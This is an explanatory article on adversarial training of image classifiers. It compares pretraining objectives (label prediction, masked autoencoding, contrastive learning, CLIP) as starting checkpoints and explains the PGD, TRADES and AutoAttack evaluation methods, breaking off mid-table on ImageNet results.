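# Which ordinary pretrained checkpoints are the best starting points for adversarial training?

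## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer when a picture is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. During training, an algorithm alters each picture to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. For years, researchers started with random weights. More recently, many have started from a checkpoint, which is the saved weights of a network already trained on a large collection of images (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar et al., 2025, *A Guide to Robust Generalization*).

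Nearly all widely used checkpoints in public repositories were trained without adversarial examples, as Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. These ordinary checkpoints differ in their pretraining objective, the task the network first learned. Some networks learned to predict the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Others learned to reconstruct hidden patches of an image (masked autoencoding), match two views of the same image (contrastive learning) or match images with their captions (CLIP). The best starting point for adversarial training depends partly on which attacks are used to test the finished network and what counts as success.

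### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier gives an image x a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies x as class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image z within a distance ε of x that the classifier does not assign to c. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget.

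Most work on image classifiers measures the distance with the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A digital photograph usually stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides these by 255 before the image enters the network. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets an attack change each value by at most 4 on the original scale, or 1.6% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 116 and 124. The norm does not limit how many values change, so an attack may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image at once, each in the direction that does the most harm.

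Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier. The usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are about one thirty-second and one sixteenth of half the range.

### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum. With θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the classification loss:

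$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attack can cause with any change within the budget. Training looks for weights that make this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimum.

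Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network at a reasonable cost, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

and it runs as follows.

1. Start from the image itself, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the image. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss.
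3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
4. Project the result (the Π in the formula): pull any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, K.

With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, the attack might start the red value of 120 at 122, raise it to 123 and then 124, and leave it there because the projection cancels every further increase.

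After the attack, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, then moves to the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation for smooth losses and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still steadily lowered the adversarial loss. Every attack step adds another pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation.

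PGD's fixed step size α is a weakness, since a poor choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks progress at preset points (with 100 iterations, the first is at iteration 22). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

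Training on attacked images alone, as in the formula above, is classic adversarial training. Its main rival is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered images that it gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a change of answer that an attack can push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term:

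$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x, and x′ is the attacked image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the network gives both images the same class probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The KL term ignores the label, so it penalises any change of prediction under attack, including a change away from a wrong answer. The weight on this term is β. Zhang and colleagues, who write β as 1/λ and mostly set it to 1 or 6, found that increasing it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and raises accuracy on attacked ones.

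Their toy example shows how sharp the conflict can be in principle. Points lie on a line, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly scores 100% on unaltered points but 0% under attack, because the attacker can always move a point into a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. Natural images may not behave like this, but no training method can rule out such a conflict.

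The name TRADES refers to more than one procedure. In the original algorithm, the attack maximises the KL term, not the classification loss, and starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the KL term's gradient is zero at the image itself. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also describes an attack on the KL term. Heuillet and colleagues instead use the same attack on the classification loss for both classic adversarial training and TRADES, which makes their comparison of the two losses cleaner but departs from the original algorithm.

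### What the training starts from

Training can begin from random weights, an ordinary checkpoint, or a robust checkpoint, meaning one whose pretraining already included adversarial examples. Starting from a robust checkpoint reuses an expensive training run that somebody else has already done. An ordinary checkpoint provides features learned for its pretraining objective on unaltered images, so any robustness has to come from the later training.

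A pretrained classification network has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns the features into class scores. A new task usually has new classes, so the final layer normally starts from random weights even when the backbone comes from a checkpoint. Full fine-tuning then updates every weight, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the final layer.

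The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning matters a good deal for robustness, because only full fine-tuning can repair features that change greatly when the image changes slightly. Linear probing leaves the features as they are and can only train a final layer that relies less on the worst of them. Either method can use unaltered images or attacked ones, and full fine-tuning on unaltered images is called standard fine-tuning. Below, "adversarial fine-tuning" means full fine-tuning on attacked images unless stated otherwise.

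### Three measures of a good start

**Final accuracy** is a pair of numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the finished network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Since an attack may leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues also use what they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero up to the target. This average is higher for a network that classifies well under changes smaller than the largest allowed.

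**Computation** is the work a training run needs to reach a stated accuracy. Studies measure it in epochs (full passes through the training images) or hours of processor time. Epoch counts are comparable only between runs with the same network and number of attack steps.

**Surviving advantage** is the part of a checkpoint's original lead that remains after adversarial fine-tuning. Take a checkpoint A and a comparison start 0, such as random weights in the same architecture. Let s be clean accuracy after training on unaltered images and r clean accuracy after adversarial training. The surviving share is then

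$$\frac{r_A - r_0}{s_A - s_0}$$

The formula uses clean accuracy because networks without adversarial training have hardly any robust accuracy. It needs four training runs, and its results become unstable when the original lead is small.

Published work often lacks the runs on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, criticises robustness papers for this omission and partly addresses it with a simpler measure, the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network minus that of a reference network with ordinary training. This difference shows how much clean accuracy one network loses for robustness, while the surviving share compares the losses from two starting checkpoints. A checkpoint keeps its whole lead if it loses no more clean accuracy in adversarial training than the comparison network does. The difference also depends on the choice of reference. For the ImageNet models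 in Bunzel's collection, the average gap to a reference of the same architecture is about half the gap to the best classifier of any kind.

The measures can disagree. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, in which two checkpoints, A and B, share an architecture and go through the same adversarial fine-tuning, alongside a network with random weights.

| Invented example | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Random weights |
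|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 44% | 46% | 35% |
| Epochs to reach 40% robust accuracy | 10 | 25 | never |
| Surviving share of the lead over random weights | 14/20 = 70% | 11/14 = 79% | – |

A has higher clean accuracy and needs less than half the training to reach 40% robust accuracy. B ends with higher robust accuracy and keeps a larger share of its original lead. A is the better choice for someone who can train for only 12 epochs, while B is better for someone who can complete a full run and expects every image to be attacked. The larger share that B keeps is not by itself a reason to prefer it, because B started with a smaller lead and still ends with lower clean accuracy.

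### Why every robust accuracy needs its attack and its budget

Robust accuracy measured under any particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may miss vulnerable images that a stronger one would find. Mądry and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

Taking more steps does not fix every weakness in an attack. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. An attack that follows this gradient then stops making progress, so the network looks robust even though it is not. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its answers.

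AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings, guards against this. The first attack runs APGD for 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss. The second runs APGD on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

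The gap between robust accuracy under a simpler attack and under AutoAttack varies by model, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models, and AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, in 13 cases by more than ten points. It also reversed the ranking of two CIFAR-10 models, whose original papers had reported 68.7% and 62.5% but which scored 36.5% and 59.5% under AutoAttack. APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone, with 100 iterations, still had them in the wrong order, at 71.4% and 61.7%.

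Those are the bad cases, and several of the models with the largest drops were not trained with plain adversarial training. For models that were, a short attack can give results close to AutoAttack's. Ngnawé and colleagues ran both 10-step APGD and AutoAttack on eight results from one architecture, and robust accuracy was 0.6 to 2.0 points lower under AutoAttack. They relied on the short attack elsewhere because it covers a whole range of budgets in five minutes or less, while AutoAttack takes from four hours to more than a day. So a ten-point lead under 10-step APGD probably reflects a real difference, but a one-point lead may vanish under AutoAttack. Heuillet and colleagues test with AutoAttack and Ngnawé and colleagues mainly with 10-step APGD, so their robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

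Robust accuracies measured at different attack budgets are not directly comparable. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. A checkpoint with results only at 4/255 will therefore tend to look better than one with results only at 8/255, regardless of which is the better starting point. There is no safe way to convert between the two budgets, because one network may lose accuracy slowly as the budget grows while another keeps its accuracy up to 4/255 and then loses it quickly, so their ranking can reverse. The budget usually affects training as well, because researchers tend to train and test at the same budget, and a checkpoint that adapts well to attacks at 4/255 may fail to adapt at 8/255.

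Bunzel takes his models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, which tests CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255 under the l-infinity norm. Averaging over both budgets would therefore also mix datasets, and Bunzel keeps the two separate.

### Why the start could matter when every weight changes

The starting checkpoint can affect the final model even though full fine-tuning may change every weight. Mądry and colleagues describe the outer problem of adversarial training as non-convex, which means that the loss can have many separate minima, and where a run ends can depend on where it began. If the loss had a single valley, gradient descent would reach the bottom from anywhere, given enough time, and a checkpoint could save computation but not improve the result.

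Limited training time and data also make the starting weights matter. Heuillet and colleagues fine-tune networks of 5 to 90 million weights for 5 or 50 epochs on small datasets. These datasets have too few images to determine that many weights, so many settings fit the training set about equally well but perform differently on new images. A short run tends to reach a setting near its starting point, and a backbone pretrained on millions of images may have better settings nearby than a randomly initialized one.

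The same closeness can do harm. Features that work well on unaltered images may rest on faint patterns that an attack can erase within a budget of 4/255, and adversarial training then has to undo part of the pretraining. Ngnawé and colleagues see signs of this in their training curves, where steps that lower the loss on clean images can raise it on attacked ones when training starts from an ordinary checkpoint. The severity of this conflict may well depend on which patterns the network learned to use under its pretraining objective.

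## How do the pretraining objectives differ before any adversarial training?

A pretraining loss determines which information in an image is useful to the network. In a photograph of a goldfinch on a wire fence, a network trained to name the bird needs its yellow and black plumage and can ignore the fence, while one trained to fill in missing parts of the photograph needs the colour and position of the wires. After fine-tuning, both networks may recognise birds equally well, but adversarial training would start from different features in each.

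### Predicting labels

Supervised pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss on unaltered, labelled images, usually from ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-1k is a subset of a larger collection, called either ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes.

Learning any pattern that separates the classes lowers this loss, even a pattern no person would use. If the goldfinches in the training set mostly sit on fences, for example, detecting fence wires lowers the loss. The network can discard details that don't help separate the classes, such as the number of birds or the way they face. With 22,000 classes it can discard less, because it has to separate many more kinds of similar things.

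### Rebuilding hidden patches

Masked autoencoding (MAE) needs no labels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divided each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and hid a random 75% of them. An encoder, which later serves as the backbone, processes only the 49 visible patches. A much smaller decoder then takes the encoder's output, together with placeholders for the 147 hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixel values. With M for the set of hidden patches, x_i for the true pixel values of patch i and x̂_i for the predicted ones, the loss is, up to a constant,

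$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2$$

Pretraining usually uses the ImageNet-1k images without their labels, and the decoder is discarded afterwards. The high masking ratio matters because a network could fill a few small gaps by extending lines and colours from neighbouring patches.

MAE's squared-error loss counts every pixel value equally, so a patch of wire matters as much as a patch of plumage. The features must therefore keep colour, position and texture, but the loss does not directly reward the network for giving two goldfinches similar features. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a benchmark of public checkpoints, shows the effect on ViT-B, the "base" size of the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With linear probing, which trains a single linear layer on frozen features, MAE reached 67.7% on ImageNet, almost ten points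 less than DINO, a method that matches different views of the same image. After full fine-tuning both reached 83.4%, which suggests that MAE's features held useful information that a single linear layer could not extract.

Other masked methods change what the network has to predict. In BEiT and PeCo, a separate, previously trained network assigns each patch a code from a fixed list, and the new network learns to predict the codes of the hidden patches with a cross-entropy loss. Small variations in a hidden patch's texture no longer affect the loss unless they change its code. The choice of target hardly affects clean accuracy. When He and colleagues tried both targets on a larger transformer, fine-tuning gave 85.4% with normalised pixels and 85.3% with codes.

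EVA-02 goes further from pixels. Its network predicts the features that a frozen teacher, itself a large CLIP-type model, computes from the complete image. With s_i for the prediction at hidden patch i and t_i for the teacher's feature there, the loss is the negative cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{EVA-02}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{s_i\cdot t_i}{\|s_i\|\,\|t_i\|}$$

The network can drop any detail that the teacher's features don't express. The smaller EVA-02 models were trained on ImageNet-22k images, but they also gained some of what their teacher had learned from a far larger set of image-text pairs. A pretrained DINO network can also serve as the teacher, according to the survey of masked methods in *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

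### Matching views of the same image

Contrastive learning makes two views of each image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and often blurring it. The network turns each view into a vector, and the loss asks it to recognise which vectors come from the same image. Write q for the vector of one view, k₊ for the other view of the same image and k₋ for views of other images:

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{k_-}\exp(q\cdot k_-/\tau)}$$

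The constant τ sets how much the loss emphasizes the most similar wrong candidates. SimCLR uses this loss with one network and takes the k₋ from the other images in the batch. MoCo v3 computes the k vectors with a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first copy's weights, and adds a small prediction head to the first copy.

The other images in the loss prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same vector and so matches all views perfectly. DINO does without them. It trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher that sees a different view, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks spread their output over a large set of categories that have no preset meaning, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

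$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_j p_{\text{teacher}}(j\,|\,x')\,\log p_{\text{student}}(j\,|\,x)$$

DINO, a self-distillation method, avoids collapse by recentring the teacher's output and making it more peaked. All three methods normally train on ImageNet-1k without labels.

Contrastive pretraining teaches the model features that survive cropping and recolouring and still distinguish the image from others, so exact colour and position can be discarded. Of all the objectives, this is the closest to training for robustness, because it rewards features that stay stable when the image changes. But these changes are random, whereas an attack searches for the most harmful change within its perturbation budget. Random changes to the 150,528 pixel values of a 224×224 RGB image almost never come close to that worst case.

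### Matching images with captions

CLIP keeps the contrastive formula but replaces the second view with a caption. One network encodes the image as q, and another encodes its caption as k₊ and the captions of other images in the batch as the k₋. A second term swaps the roles of image and caption, and the loss averages the two terms. OpenAI trained the original model on 400 million image-text pairs. Later open versions used LAION-2B, which contains about two billion pairs from the web.

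CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so its features must keep what people write about pictures, such as the names of objects and places, styles, and the words on a sign. They can lose details that captions seldom mention, such as the number of wires in a fence. Some public checkpoints combine two objectives. A fusion checkpoint is a CLIP checkpoint that was then trained on ImageNet labels.

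### Robustness after standard fine-tuning

None of these losses involves an attack, and very small perturbations can break the resulting networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared a ViT-B trained with labels to four that started from self-supervised checkpoints. They fine-tuned those four for 100 epochs on only unaltered ImageNet-1k images, then attacked all five with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. They used l-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are an eighth and a quarter of the usual 4/255.

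| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

At 0.5/255, MAE is 11.9 points below the label-trained baseline under PGD and 4.5 points below it under AutoAttack, although its clean accuracy is higher. BEiT stays within two points of the baseline throughout. PeCo is 5.0 points above the baseline under PGD at 0.5/255 but 2.2 points below it under AutoAttack. MoCo v3 does slightly better than the masked methods, except that PeCo passes it under PGD at 1/255.

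The baseline scores 26.2% under the short gradient attack but only 6.1% under AutoAttack. For the adversarially trained networks of Ngnawé and colleagues, the gap between a short attack and AutoAttack was at most two points. A short gradient attack on an ordinary network can evidently miss most of the images that AutoAttack breaks, so rankings based on such an attack are less trustworthy.

MAE also scored low in another laboratory's test and under another norm. Xiang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned MAE network on 5,000 ImageNet images and measured 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at about 0.5/255, close to the 14.3% in the table. Huang and colleagues also tried the l2 norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image. At the smaller of their two l2 budgets, MAE was level with the baseline under PGD (58.4% against 58.7%) but again last under AutoAttack, with 5.9%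 against 13.7% to 20.9% for the others.

*Battle of the Backbones* nevertheless reports much higher robust accuracy for MAE than for label prediction. Under PGD at 1/255, its ViT-B networks scored 27.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-1k labels, 50.9% after MAE, 53.6% after DINO, 55.4% after MoCo v3 and 47.9% after CLIP on LAION-2B. The difference in attack strength probably explains much of the conflict. The two MAE networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, 83.4% and 83.6%, but at 1/255 one scores 50.9% and the other 1.9%. Under a one-step attack at 1/255, Xiang and colleagues' MAE network scored 42.8%. Accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lower figures should be closer to the true values. The label-trained baselines are also different networks, with clean accuracies of 79.2% and 81.8%.

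So whether MAE is less robust than label prediction depends on the test and the baseline, though results from the stronger attacks suggest it is. Both studies found MoCo v3 more robust than MAE. The benchmark also shows how much architecture matters. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1k labels, scored 55.3%, the same as the best ViT-B.

Self-supervised methods have a smaller lead in newer measurements. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested eight ResNet-50 networks, an older convolutional design, with frozen backbones and linear classifiers on ImageNet. Accuracy was averaged over many attacks, including universal perturbations, which use a single change to fool the network on many images. MoCo v3 averaged 40.5%, the label-trained network 34.5%, DINO 34.2% and SimCLR 32.1%. MoCo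 v3 scored eight points higher than SimCLR even though they share a loss formula. DINO roughly tied with the label-trained network, which fits an earlier finding, cited in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), that DINO pretraining doesn't make classifiers safer against adversarial examples.

Whether DINO or MoCo v3 is more robust depends on the architecture. With ResNet-50, DINO lost 55% of its clean accuracy under attack and MoCo v3 lost 46%. With ViT-B, DINO lost 42% and MoCo v3 lost 51%. A claim such as "contrastive checkpoints are more robust" should therefore name the method and the network.

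Huang and colleagues attribute MoCo v3's good result to the strong image distortions used in contrastive pretraining. Çağatan and colleagues tested a similar idea on BYOL, a self-distillation method with public checkpoints for several sets of distortions. Under image-specific attacks, the standard version lost 56% of its accuracy and the versions trained with fewer distortions lost 60%. Under universal perturbations, the standard version lost 39% and the others lost 46% to 48%. Distortions seem to help, but the effect is small against image-specific attacks, which are the ones that matter for adversarial training.

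*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) adds little. John and Behmanush fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks on small datasets and attacked them with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 of the pixel range. Their DenseNet had 88.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but at most 50.8% under random noise at any budget. Noise at the smallest budget, about a quarter of one step in pixel value, should barely reduce accuracy, so something else in the test probably lowered the scores.

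### Does reliance on fine detail explain MAE's weakness?

Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's low scores to its training target, raw pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while medium and high frequencies carry edges, texture and noise. To predict raw pixels well, a network has to devote capacity to fine detail, and the fine-tuned classifier then relies on that detail. Adversarial changes to natural images also consist largely of medium and high frequencies, so they alter the detail to which MAE is most sensitive. Codes such as those BEiT predicts leave out much of this detail.

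Two of their observations support the first half of this argument. When they filtered out the medium and high frequencies of ImageNet images, the MAE network lost more accuracy than the others. They also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each frequency, and MAE's gradients were larger at medium and high frequencies. Both results show that MAE relies more on fine detail, but not that this reliance causes the drop under attack.

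Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the target more directly by adding a term to the MAE loss that compares the reconstructed and original images in the features of a small pretrained transformer as well as in pixels. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy rose slightly. This brought MAE level with the label-trained baseline. The target therefore matters, but the extra term could help for reasons other than frequency, for example because it adds information from the small transformer's pretraining.

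They also tried a defence based on their theory, which adds learned patterns to the medium and high frequencies of each test image to leave less room for an attack there. MAE's AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 rose from 0.0% to 15.9%, while patterns at lower frequencies left it at 0.0%. But the same defence raised the label-trained network's accuracy from 0.1% to 11.9%, and that network shows no special reliance on fine detail. The much larger gain under PGD, from 1.9% to 69.3%, is even weaker evidence, because gradients could not pass through the step that selects a pattern for each image. With a selection step that lets gradients through, PGD accuracy fell to 53.8%.

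MAE's weakness under attack may come partly from fine-tuning. Its internal features deviate much more than those of BEiT and PeCo, but only in the last three layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these layers change most during fine-tuning because they have to switch from predicting pixels to predicting categories, and they note that the usual MAE settings apply larger learning rates to the pretrained layers. He and colleagues likewise describe the last layers of an autoencoder as specialised for reconstruction. If so, a different fine-tuning recipe could reduce the weakness.

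The published versions of MAE and BEiT also differ in how they mask images. BEiT hides a smaller share of the patches, and its encoder receives placeholders for the hidden ones. Frequency is still the best-supported explanation for the gap, but it has not been tested separately from these other differences. A sharper test would restrict the attack to low frequencies, where MAE's disadvantage should disappear if the frequency explanation is right.

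### What more pretraining data does

*Battle of the Backbones* reports that pretraining ViT-B with labels from the larger ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised its clean accuracy from 79.2% to 84.5% but lowered its PGD accuracy at 1/255 from 27.1% to 23.0%. ViT-S, a smaller transformer, and ConvNeXt-B show the same pattern.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a benefit from data, but for a different kind of attack. They tested 36 models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on visible changes such as geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings. None of these attacks uses the model's gradients or keeps within a small budget. The share of correctly classified images that an attack turned into errors followed

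$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

A tenfold increase in data is thus associated with a drop of 3.2 points, and the full range of dataset sizes with a drop from about 36% to 23%. Network size may explain part of this, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in network size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Most of the CLIP models did worse than expected from the size of their training data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of web captions.

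DINOv2, the successor to DINO, was trained on about 142 million selected images. Its largest version had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, 10.3%, but *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes the same family of models as "extremely vulnerable" to small gradient-based changes designed to disrupt the features, even when the attack targets no particular task. A checkpoint's good results on corrupted or stylised images are therefore no reason to expect it to resist attacks at 4/255.

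### Why these scores need not predict adversarial fine-tuning

The five networks in Huang and colleagues' comparison score between 0.0% and 0.4% under AutoAttack at 1/255. All five are therefore at or near zero at 4/255, the perturbation size usually used for adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their differences at 0.5/255 give none of them a useful advantage as a starting point.

Suppose the smallest change that fools network A on an image is 0.3/255, and for network B it is 0.6/255. In a test at 0.5/255, A fails on this image and B passes. To withstand 4/255, training has to raise A's limit about thirteenfold and B's almost sevenfold. Success depends on whether the network's features contain patterns that still separate the classes after a change of 4/255. A test at 0.5/255 does not measure this, because a network can have such patterns while its output depends on more fragile ones.

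The tested networks also differ from the usual starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues measured MAE after 100 epochs of fine-tuning on unaltered images, whereas adversarial fine-tuning normally starts from the checkpoint before those epochs. It trains the network on attacked images from early on, so a weakness that standard fine-tuning creates in the last layers may never arise.

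Even ordinary fine-tuning can change which networks are most vulnerable to attack. Çağatan and colleagues ranked their eight networks by how much accuracy they lost to image-specific attacks on ImageNet, and compared this with the ranking on other datasets. With frozen backbones the two rankings largely agreed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. After full fine-tuning the correlation fell to 0.12. Eight networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. For universal perturbations, the correlation was 0.88 even after fine-tuning, so some effects of the pretraining objective do remain when every weight can change.

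## Does an ordinary checkpoint beat random weights?

An ordinary checkpoint has almost no robust accuracy at 4/255, but adversarial training might still finish sooner, or produce a more accurate network, if it starts from one instead of from random weights. Research on ordinary training gives some reason to doubt the accuracy gain. In 2018 He, Girshick and Dollár argued in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that pretraining mostly saves time. In object detection, networks trained from random weights caught up with pretrained ones once training ran long enough, even with a tenth of the usual images.

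### Early results on small images

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that robustness is an exception. They adversarially trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. They compared training from random weights for 100 epochs with a ten-step attack to adversarially fine-tuning a checkpoint for only five epochs. The checkpoint had been pretrained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Starting from it raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, with little change in clean accuracy.

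However, their pretraining was adversarial, so these gains came from starting with a robust checkpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that ordinary pretraining "does not provide substantial robustness", and they give no figures. Five epochs at a low learning rate may be enough for a network that is already robust but far too few for an ordinary one, so their remark is little evidence about longer adversarial fine-tuning.

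Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary checkpoints in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. They adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for 40 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Starting from an ImageNet checkpoint instead of random weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points.

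Starting from random weights, the ViT-B hadn't yet learned its training set, and its training curve reached only about 30% robust accuracy on those images. The convolutional network of Hendrycks and colleagues, also trained from random weights, reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images but 45.8% on new ones, so it needed more data or better features to generalise.

The 16-point gap probably overstates the benefit of a checkpoint when there is time to train for longer. Forty epochs is short for a transformer with random weights, and Mo and colleagues give 300 as typical for ordinary training on ImageNet. They found no benefit from training for 80 epochs, but their default models all start from checkpoints, so this doesn't rule out random weights catching up. Using Imagenette also favours the checkpoint. Mo and colleagues chose a version whose test images are absent from the pretraining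 set, but its training images come from ImageNet, so the checkpoint had already learned from them with their labels.

### The comparison on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared random weights with a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-1k labels as starting points for adversarial training. They trained on ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and two APGD steps per image, then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images. The checkpoint had been pretrained on the same images and labels, so extra data cannot explain any gain.

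They then made two more changes, always starting from the checkpoint. They added heavy augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images, erases parts of them, blends pairs and pastes pieces of one image into another. They also extended training from 50 to 300 epochs.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy, and each column includes the changes from the columns to its left. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses convolutions but, like a ViT, splits the image into 16 by 16 pixel patches and keeps that resolution throughout. A ConvStem uses a few small convolutions in place of the layer that splits the image into patches.

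| Clean / robust accuracy | Random weights | Checkpoint | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 71.0 / 46.5 | 72.4 / 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 69.1 / 47.5 | 72.7 / 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 64.5 / 38.5 | 69.0 / 44.2 |
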